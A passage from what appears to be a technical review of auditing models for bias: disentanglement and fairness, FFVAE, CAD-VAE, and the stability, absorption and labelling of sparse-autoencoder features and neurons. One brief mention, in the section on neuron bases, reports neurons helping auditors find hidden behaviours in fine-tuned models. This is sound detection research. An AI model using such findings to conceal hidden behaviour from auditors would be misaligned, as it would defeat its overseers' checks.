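Accuracy could explain this, because more disentangled representations also gave more accurate predictions, and a predictor that makes fewer mistakes has less room to be unfair when y and s are independent. To adjust for accuracy, Locatello and colleagues took each model's disentanglement and unfairness scores and subtracted the average scores of the five other models closest to it in accuracy. The remaining correlations were weaker but mostly had the same sign. The exceptions were Modularity, as before, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D (a set of computer-generated scenes), and DCI Disentanglement, MIG and SAP on SmallNORB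 (a set of toy photographs). SmallNORB is the only one of the seven datasets made of photographs, so the score with the strongest overall result was among the exceptions on the most realistic images.

A developer who can't measure disentanglement needs another way to choose a good representation. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing by accuracy. They repeatedly drew a dataset, a random seed, a target and a sensitive factor, and trained a classifier on every available representation. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

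That figure is unlikely to carry over to hiring or lending. In the experiment, the sensitive factor has no value for predicting the target, so using it can only be a mistake. Where group and outcome are correlated, a classifier can become more accurate by using the group, so a developer who selects for accuracy may also select for unfairness. Even for independent factors, the method works only if disentanglement drives both accuracy and fairness. The 2019 paper stated that disentangled representations allow developers to train fairer classifiers, but Locatello wrote more cautiously in a later thesis that they "might help".

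The main correlation has similar limits. Locatello and colleagues observed a large collection of models without changing disentanglement on its own, and they note that a different collection could give a different result. Some other property of the representations, such as how much small detail they retain, might improve both disentanglement and fairness. Low unfairness also doesn't amount to an audit, because a developer who learns that one representation produces smaller gaps than another still doesn't know which coordinate follows the sensitive factor, or whether the remaining gap comes from that coordinate.

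### Tying coordinates to labelled attributes

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, avoided the search for the sensitive coordinate by deciding in advance where it would be. Their model, the flexibly fair variational autoencoder (FFVAE), needs labels for the sensitive attributes a₁, a₂ and so on during training. It divides the representation into a part b, with one coordinate bⱼ for each attribute aⱼ, and a part z for everything else. Training maximises

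E[log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b)] − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The four terms do the following:

1. The term log p(x | z, b) rewards accurate reconstruction of the input.
2. The term with α rewards accurate prediction of each attribute aⱼ from its own coordinate bⱼ.
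3. The term with γ penalises any dependence between z and the bⱼ, or among the bⱼ. To estimate it, a second network tries to distinguish real representations from ones whose parts come from different, randomly shuffled cases. If the second network can do no better than chance, the parts are independent.
4. The last term keeps the representation close to a simple fixed distribution, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder.

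A user who wants predictions that don't depend on sex deletes the coordinate for sex or replaces it with random noise, then trains a classifier on the result. To protect a subgroup such as Black women over 60, the user deletes the coordinates for race, sex and age. The user doesn't need to know these attributes for the people the classifier is applied to.

An auditor could borrow two checks from Creager and colleagues' evaluation. Both use a frozen encoder and data held out from its training. In the first, a classifier should be able to predict aⱼ from bⱼ alone, and in the second, another classifier should be unable to predict aⱼ from the rest of the representation. A weak classifier can pass the second check by missing information about aⱼ that is still there. In Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, a small neural network recovered sex when a linear classifier could not.

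The results were best on artificial data. Creager and colleagues built a dataset of simple white shapes in which shape and horizontal position were correlated, and trained classifiers to predict position without discriminating by shape. Deleting the shape coordinate almost eliminated the difference in positive predictions between shapes, with little loss of accuracy. Two comparison methods did not use labels, so Creager and colleagues deleted whichever coordinate was most correlated with shape. That reduced the difference by no more than about 0.05.

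FFVAE's results were more mixed on real data. One test used statistics on 1,994 American neighbourhoods to predict violent crime. The sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who speak English poorly. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives at a given level of fairness, but not for every combination of attributes. Another test used more than 200,000 celebrity photographs to predict heavy makeup, with "male", "chubby" and "eyeglasses" as sensitive attributes. No method was best in every case, and no setting of FFVAE gave a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses. Creager and colleagues had picked these three attributes partly because they were only weakly correlated with one another.

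FFVAE uses labels to define its meaningful coordinates, so it hardly depends on the factors being identifiable. Its b coordinates cover only the labeled attributes. A spurious cue that nobody labeled would end up somewhere in z, mixed with everything else.

### Why correlation makes separation harder

In most real populations, sensitive attributes are correlated with other factors. This correlation puts FFVAE's third term in conflict with its other terms. Suppose z and b₁ reveal a person's income and sex exactly. If income and sex are correlated, z and b₁ must be correlated too, and training can make them independent only by discarding information about income or sex. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) makes this point for the fully supervised case, where every factor has a label. It proposes the weaker requirement that the parts of a representation be independent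 among cases that share the same value of an attribute, though they may be correlated overall.

Correlation between the true factors is a bigger problem when a model learns without labels. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent coordinates, a disentangled model cannot fit the data as well as the best entangled one. In their example, a model with independent coordinates for height and foot length would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. A model with one coordinate for overall size and another for deviations from the usual proportions avoids this mistake.

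If q and g have a correlation of 0.3, u and v are independent, and a model built on u and v (rescaled to equal variance) fits perfectly. The disentangled model, which treats q and g as independent, has a lower average log-likelihood per file, by −½ ln(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.047. Over 10,000 files the difference adds up to about 470, so the data are roughly e⁴⁷⁰ times less probable under the disentangled model. When the factors are independent, the true solution fits as well as its rotated alternatives, but with this correlation it fits worse, and the gap in total log-likelihood grows with more data.

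The theorem concerns models that fit perfectly, and practical training methods add other pressures that might favour the true factors. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 2,880 models without labels, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. In artificial image sets, they made one factor of a pair follow the other, with a random spread of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factor's range. A smaller spread means a stronger correlation. They measured how far the two factors in each pair shared coordinates.

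| Correlated pair | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair, at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, though by much less on the last two. On Shapes3D, the models typically learned one coordinate that changed size and angle together and another that changed them in opposite directions, like u and v. When one of the correlated factors was the target and the other was the sensitive factor, unfairness rose too. Disentanglement scores computed over all the factors did not reveal the problem, because the other factors were still well separated. A developer could therefore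 report a good overall score for a representation that separates every pair of factors except the sensitive attribute and the target.

### Repairs with a few labels or with pairs

The entangled models still contained the information about the separate factors. Träuble and colleagues gave one of them images with a large object and a small viewing angle, a combination absent from its training data. The model reconstructed these images well and placed them in its representation where they extended the existing pattern. The two factors formed a regular grid in the representation, but the grid was at an angle to the coordinate axes.

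A small number of labels can remove much of the entanglement between two correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues used labels for the two factors to find the two latent coordinates that mattered most, fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. On Shapes3D with the strongest correlation, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 typical of other pairs. With a weaker correlation (a spread of 0.4), 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

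Linear regression did not work when the mixture spanned more than two coordinates or when a factor had no natural order. The second case is relevant to audits because race has no natural order. Replacing the regression with a small neural network helped in such cases.

Pairs of images worked even better, without any labels. The method, from Locatello and collaborators, trains a variational autoencoder on two images that share some factors, and doesn't need to know which ones:

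1. It encodes both images and measures how much they differ in each coordinate.
2. It treats a coordinate as shared if the difference falls below a threshold, set halfway between the largest and the smallest difference.
3. It replaces each shared coordinate with the average of the two values.
4. It reconstructs both images, so whatever differs between them has to go through the few coordinates that it did not average.

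A mixed solution does badly here because a change in g alone alters both u and v, and averaging either one spoils the reconstruction. When Träuble and colleagues trained this method on correlated data, using pairs that differed in a single factor, it often reached a perfect DCI score at every strength of correlation. Unfairness fell sharply, in some models to zero. Their pairs followed the correlation, so when a pair differed only in size, the difference was usually small.

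Träuble and colleagues had the true factors and could change one while keeping the others the same. They concede that this may be impossible for a person's sex or race. Pairs with inaccurate descriptions can also do harm. In Locatello's experiments, older methods that rely on information about which factors changed got considerably worse when that information listed only one change and there were others. An auditor who believes that two résumés differ only in ethnicity could also be missing other differences.

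### Separating attributes in photographs of real faces

Faces combine all these difficulties, since sex is correlated with makeup, hair and much else. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) separated gender from the rest of the representation and showed the result as images. They trained a network that can turn an image into a representation and back, and divided the representation into a part for gender and a part for everything else. Setting the gender part to zero and running the network backwards produces an image that should contain no information about gender. In some of their examples, skin tone changed as well, because it was correlated with gender in the celebrity photographs used. People can see this change in the images, whereas a table of accuracy and fairness figures would not have shown it.

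*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the representation into four parts: one for the target, one for the sensitive attribute, one for information the two share, and one for the background. If the target is smiling and the sensitive attribute is gender, makeup and moustaches belong in the shared part. The target and sensitive parts should be conditionally independent given the shared part. Training requires labels for both the target and the sensitive attribute.

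The method only approximates this goal. Ma and colleagues want to minimise the conditional mutual information, which depends on the shared part. In practice, they train one classifier to predict the target from the sensitive part alone and another to predict the sensitive attribute from the target part alone, and adjust the encoder until both classifiers' predictions are as uncertain as possible. They justify this as minimising a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. But the lower bound can fall while the quantity itself stays high, so the argument gives no guarantee and the case for the method rests on experiments.

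The table shows results for two sets of face photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute in both. Smaller gaps mean fairer predictions. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, FADES and FairDisCo. FADES also has a part for shared information, while FairDisCo is designed to make the representation independent of the sensitive attribute.

| Method | Smiling: accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap | Over 35: accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
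|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.112 | 0.817 | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| FADES | 0.918 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.812 | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| FFVAE | 0.892 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.766 | 0.269 | 0.201 |
| FairDisCo | 0.839 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.766 | 0.266 | 0.200 |

CAD-VAE had the smallest equalized-odds gap on both datasets, but on the smiling task its demographic-parity gap was more than twice FairDisCo's. Ma and colleagues tuned every method for equalized odds, which makes the demographic-parity comparison less fair. CAD-VAE's design probably also contributes, because its classifier uses the shared part along with the target part. It therefore keeps cues correlated with gender, which tends to preserve differences in overall rates. FFVAE, which enforces full independence, had a smaller demographic-parity gap on the smiling task but lower accuracy. Which result is preferable depends on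 whether the task justifies using the shared cues.

Recent methods still rely on labels for the sensitive attribute. *SHaSaM* (2026), on recognising facial attributes, aims for features that do not vary with the sensitive attribute, so it provides no separate coordinate for that attribute. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a network with one branch for disease and another for age, sex and ethnicity. After training, the developers keep only the encoder and the disease branch. An auditor who receives the finished model would therefore have to look for the demographic attributes in the encoder that both branches shared.

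## Reading factors out of trained networks with sparse autoencoders

Auditors usually receive a finished language model or image classifier that was not trained to separate factors, so they have to extract the factors afterwards. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

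The dictionary is large because a network can represent more concepts than a layer has coordinates by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Any one text involves only a few of those concepts. Zhou and Klindt relied on this sparsity assumption to recover single factors from a linear mixture.

### A TopK sparse autoencoder, step by step

Let x be the activations of one layer for one input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write the most popular version, the TopK SAE, as

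z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

W is the encoder matrix, b is a learned offset, and each column of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature. The code z lists how active each feature is.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one that rises with mentions of women and one with mentions of nursing. The dictionary holds three features: "woman" (1, 0), "nurse" (0, 1) and "female nurse" (0.6, 0.8). The offset is zero, the rows of W equal the three features, and only one feature may be active (k = 1). A female nurse's résumé produces x = (1.2, 1.7).

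1. The encoder scores each feature. "Woman" gets 1.2, "nurse" gets 1.7, and "female nurse" gets 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.7 = 2.08.
2. The sparsifier keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so z = (0, 0, 2.08).
3. The dictionary turns the code back into activations: x̂ = 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.248, 1.664).
4. The loss is the squared error, (1.2 − 1.248)² + (1.7 − 1.664)² = 0.0036.

Training repeats these steps over millions of activations and adjusts W, D and b to reduce the loss. Older SAEs add a penalty for large codes to the loss instead of fixing k. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs turn 768 activation values into 4,096 features, of which at most 40 can be active at once.

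The autoencoder's loss doesn't refer to concepts such as women or nurses, so someone has to label the features after training, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local optima, so two runs can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. All nine received the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

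Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used a matching algorithm to pair each feature with a counterpart in another run. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) with those of the same counterpart. Two runs shared only 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, runs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine runs to compare, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other.

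Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its assigned counterpart in another run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. So an auditor who finds no feature for Tamil speakers in one SAE can't conclude that the model lacks one.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) got a more hopeful result than Paulo and Belrose in *Position*, which urges researchers to measure consistency routinely. They averaged the cosine similarity over all matched pairs of features and got 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The two findings are partly compatible, since many pairs can match poorly even when the average is 0.80. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, studied a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results.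 But the papers disagree about TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than the older kind and Song and colleagues found among the most stable.

Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
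| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is a problem for audits that concern small minorities. A feature for a rarely mentioned ethnic group or disability would probably fall in the upper rows of the table, where a second run is least likely to reproduce it.

Instability doesn't prove that the features are wrong. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. The best-matching 80 entries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but similarity between runs was only 0.77. An SAE with more entries than there are true features can represent one true feature in several acceptable ways, and different runs learn different ones.

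### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also cover fewer cases than its label suggests. *Feature splitting* occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A "female" feature might similarly split into features for pronouns, first names and women's organisations. An auditor who switched off only the pronoun feature would leave the others in place.

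Chanin and colleagues consider splitting manageable because the narrow features are still easy to recognise. They detect it by training a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If accuracy jumps when a feature is added, the concept has probably split. An auditor with sex labels for some of the data could use the same test to check whether sex has split.

Absorption is harder to notice. In the example with the nurse's résumé, the activations included 1.2 units of "woman", but that feature's value in the code was zero. The "female nurse" feature had absorbed the "woman" component, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two.

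Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "pregnant" occurs only with "woman". The SAE's version of feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and its version of feature 1 pointed in the combined direction of both. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

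The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to track words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short", where a separate feature for "short" was active instead. That feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, which made up the difference. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if the "starts with S" component was removed from it beforehand.

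Absorption could reverse the result of an audit. Suppose an auditor has no record of applicants' sex and infers it from a "female" feature. The feature does not activate for 300 women whose résumés mention a women's rugby team, because a more specific feature has absorbed it.

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |
| Women with the "female" feature active | 700 | 350 (50%) |
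| Women with the "female" feature inactive | 300 | 50 (17%) |

The model shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women. But the auditor sees a shortlisting rate of 50% where the feature is active and 42% (550 of 1,300) where it is inactive, and concludes that the model slightly favours women.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and warn against relying on single features to track bias. None of the public Gemma SAEs they compared identified first letters as well as a linear probe.

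### Making the codes identifiable

Song and colleagues compared dictionaries. An auditor also needs the codes to be stable, because the codes determine which applicants count as "female". Nelson and colleagues' definition covers both. Take two SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, trained independently on unlimited data. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering and sign change of the features, Π, gives

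‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

This is statistical identifiability, which requires only that the runs agree.

#### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

A stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same features will activate on a given input. Nelson and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states that, for a certain dictionary, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

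The three-feature dictionary shows why. If two features may be active, two codes reproduce x = (1.2, 1.7) exactly:

- 1.2 × "woman" + 1.7 × "nurse"
- 2 × "female nurse" + 0.1 × "nurse"

Even if two runs learned identical dictionaries, the "woman" value would still be 1.2 in one and 0 in the other. Nelson and colleagues' proof uses the same idea, with two pairs of features that span the same plane.

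The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and a trained SAE might not learn one. But measurements on Pythia-160M suggest that the problem does occur in trained SAEs. Matched dictionary entries from two TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.81, yet only about 40% of the features active in either run on a given input were active in both. Each run had 40 active features per input, so the two runs shared about 23.

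#### The approximate restricted isometry condition

The two codes for the résumé differ by 1.2 × "woman" + 1.6 × "nurse" − 2 × "female nurse", which adds up to exactly zero. To exclude such cases, the dictionary must not shrink the difference between two codes to nothing. The restricted isometry property, a condition from signal processing, requires this of every sparse code z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

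When δ is small, features that are active together are nearly at right angles. Nobody can check this for every set of 40 features out of 4,096, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They draw two inputs at random, pool the features active on either one, and apply the condition to codes that use only those features.

Theorem 3.6 states that two SAEs agree on dictionary and codes, up to Π and a small error, if they satisfy this condition and reconstruct the data well. The error shrinks to zero as reconstruction becomes perfect. The theorem also requires the active features to occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. While checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

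The assumption about combinations matters for audits because it rules out a feature that always appears together with another. A dictionary in which "pregnant" always activates alongside "woman" violates the assumption, but one that has absorbed "woman" into "pregnant" may satisfy it. The theorem can therefore guarantee that two runs agree on the dictionary with the absorbed feature, even though an auditor would find it misleading.

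#### Three changes to the model

1. **Negative values.** An ordinary TopK SAE allows only positive codes, so it often stores a direction and its opposite as separate features. The new version, AbsTopK, keeps the k largest values regardless of sign.
2. **A penalty on overlap.** An extra term in the loss pushes features that are active together towards right angles. Nelson and colleagues call the result iSAE, for identifiable SAE.
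3. **A multistep encoder.** With k = 2, the simple encoder in the example would keep "female nurse" at 2.08 and "nurse" at 1.7, and reconstruct the second activation as 3.36 instead of 1.7 because it counts nursing twice. The new encoder revises its code over five rounds, so it can correct for such overlaps. This version is iSAE-ME.

The table shows the overlap in active features between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. DINOv2 is an image model. The last column is a score for removing a spurious cue from a classifier by setting features to zero, where higher is better.

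| Version | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Spurious-cue removal, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.381 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.330 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.348 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.293 |

The three changes together almost eliminated the instability on artificial data made from random features. On real activations, the version with all three changes had less overlap than the ordinary TopK SAE, although it reconstructed the activations best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main obstacle. The best result on Pythia came from making only one of the changes, allowing negative values, which raised agreement from about 23 to 31 of the 40 active features.

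The ordinary TopK SAE did best at removing spurious cues, the test closest to an auditor's work. Nelson and colleagues suggest the test may favour it, because in a TopK SAE a value of zero clearly means a concept is absent. Still, better agreement between runs did not make the features more useful for this purpose.

### Do the features match real concepts?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that true features may exist and that most SAEs are too small to find them all. They assume that every activation is a sparse combination of fixed "atomic" features, with at most K active at once. They prove that if the atomic features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many. The theorem doesn't show that atomic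 features exist, but it implies that there is only one efficient set if they do.

Their second result, the recovery principle, is that larger SAEs recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. Features from a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

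The theory also predicts that absorbed features will return in larger SAEs. A 512-feature SAE had a feature for the initial letter "a" that was active on 88 to 100% of the test cases beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still covered every "ah" case but only 24 to 39% of the cases for the other three prefixes. With 131,072 features, coverage was back to 93 to 100%. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused it.

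Peng and colleagues' results suggest, at least for the models they tested, that Chanin and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE would not solve absorption. But an auditor would still have to choose k without knowing the true K, and allowing too many active features also does harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the true features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

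Even under the atomic theory, features that form a hierarchy have no unique direction. If "pregnant" (with activity p and direction d_p) occurs only with "woman" (activity w and direction d_w), then for any positive λ

w·d_w + p·d_p = (w + λp)·d_w + p·(d_p − λd_w)

Both sides give the same activations and have the same features active on the same texts. An auditor could therefore learn which texts involve "woman" but not how much of the activation to subtract to remove "pregnant".

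Persistence across sizes also does not prove that a feature is real, for the same reason that agreement between seeds does not. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers the true structure, whether a feature's label is accurate, whether the original model uses the feature, and whether the feature is useful for a task. A positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the others. They add that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs can produce plausible-looking explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. A convincing "female" feature is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor runs the same analysis on an untrained network.

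*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another review, advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one approximate decomposition among several. For a known attribute, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe. They see a stronger case for SAEs in exploration, where a reusable list of features can reveal something nobody had thought to label. The advice to start with a probe fits most audits for sex or race when the auditor has some labels.

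### Reading single neurons

An auditor can avoid a second round of training by reading the network's own neurons. In a language model, each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the activations passed to later layers. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a group of neurons would generally change the model's output, but reordering them would not. The coordinates are therefore fixed for any one trained model, so two auditors will look at the same neurons. This doesn't guarantee that a neuron tracks a true factor, or that a retrained model would contain the same neuron.

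Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that roughly 90% of the halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main role. Another 7% have two related roles, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

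These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise. They depend on what counts as one role and on how many weak activations the analyst includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neurons can also split a concept, much as SAE features do. Cammarata found that a small image model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger models had separate neurons for specific cars. An auditor might likewise find several neurons for different kinds of women and none for women in general.

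In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have more than one role, because it can contribute one concept for different reasons on different inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that promotes "she" might similarly respond to women in some texts and to ships in others, and an auditor who switched it off would affect both.

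Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Information about an applicant's sex may be spread out in the same way, so there may be no single neuron to test.

Another difficulty is the number of neurons to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 8% of neurons in the parts of a model chosen for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold.

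In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Comparing each neuron in such a model with its counterpart in the original shows what changed. A bank or employer that adapts an open model could give an auditor both versions to compare.

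## Naming the factors and finding biases nobody listed

Identifiability fixes the coordinates of a representation only up to their order and sign, so an auditor needs information from outside the representation to name them. The auditor may have good reason to believe that one coordinate varies with sex and still not know which one, or which end of it corresponds to women.

### Attaching a name

The most direct way to find the coordinate that represents sex is to record the sex of some of the people in the data and see which coordinate predicts it best. A small sample can mislead, because chance alone produces some strong correlations. If the coordinates are normally distributed and the sample has 25 women and 25 men, about one in 100 irrelevant coordinates will correlate with sex at 0.36 or more in either direction. Among 65,536 irrelevant coordinates, about one will reach 0.57. An auditor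 should therefore choose the coordinate with one group of people and test it on another.

An auditor without labels can look at what changes along a coordinate. If the model can turn a representation back into an image, the auditor can raise one coordinate in small steps, hold the others fixed and view the resulting images. This is called a latent traversal. Real images with the highest and lowest values of the coordinate provide a second check that doesn't depend on how well the model generates images.

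Sparse autoencoders have too many features for anyone to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have language models describe them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out one procedure:

1. Measure the feature's activation on every token (a word or part of a word) in 50,000 short fragments of web text.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask when the feature is active.
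3. Give the explanation to a second language model and ask it to predict the activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test. The descriptions and the test texts come from separate sets of articles, and two language models each test the descriptions the other wrote. Some test texts are deliberately hard because they activate a similar feature but not the one described.

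For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to match each feature to a word from a large vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no word for what a feature represents, the feature would get the name of something else.

### How a name can be wrong

Suppose 80 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men in a set of photographs have long hair, and one coordinate follows hair length exactly. The coordinate will predict sex correctly for 170 of the 200 people, so a test on new photographs from the same source will seem to confirm that "sex" is the right name for it. Only the 20 women with short hair and the 10 men with long hair reveal the mistake, because it misclassifies all of them. An auditor has to look for such exceptions, since a random sample contains few.

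Absorption causes a different error, in which a "female" feature stays inactive for some women. *DECODE* (2026) points out that checks on one feature at a time miss this, since each feature looks coherent on its own. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes another test, which is to write new texts that fit the feature's description and see whether they activate it. This can expose the gaps if the new texts include cases the feature misses.

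An accurate description can also fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined labels that experts had written for 722 features of two small language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. Ten features at a single point in one model were labeled "she". An auditor who switches off one of them and sees no effect has not tested the other nine.

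McCann measures in bits how well a label identifies a feature. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Some of this overlap is harmless. Of the 106 labels that experts used more than once, 60 covered features in different layers, where the same concept may well recur.

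The usual scores cannot detect shared labels because they measure only whether a description predicts one feature's activations. McCann proposes giving a judge two texts, one that activates only the described feature and one that activates only a similar feature. A good description should let the judge tell the texts apart, while one that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann has not yet tried this on machine-written labels.

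### Shortcut detection with variational autoencoders

Inspecting coordinates can also reveal factors that nobody was looking for. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, used this to search image and audio datasets for spurious cues, which they call shortcuts. The method works as follows:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the dataset, with extra weight on the term that pushes its coordinates towards independence. Müller and colleagues used 10 or 32 coordinates.
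2. Encode every image and record its average value on each coordinate.
3. For each coordinate, compare the distributions of these values in every pair of classes. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the values in one class would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. Keep the largest distance.
4. Train a linear classifier on the frozen representation to predict the class, and add up the absolute weights it gives each coordinate.
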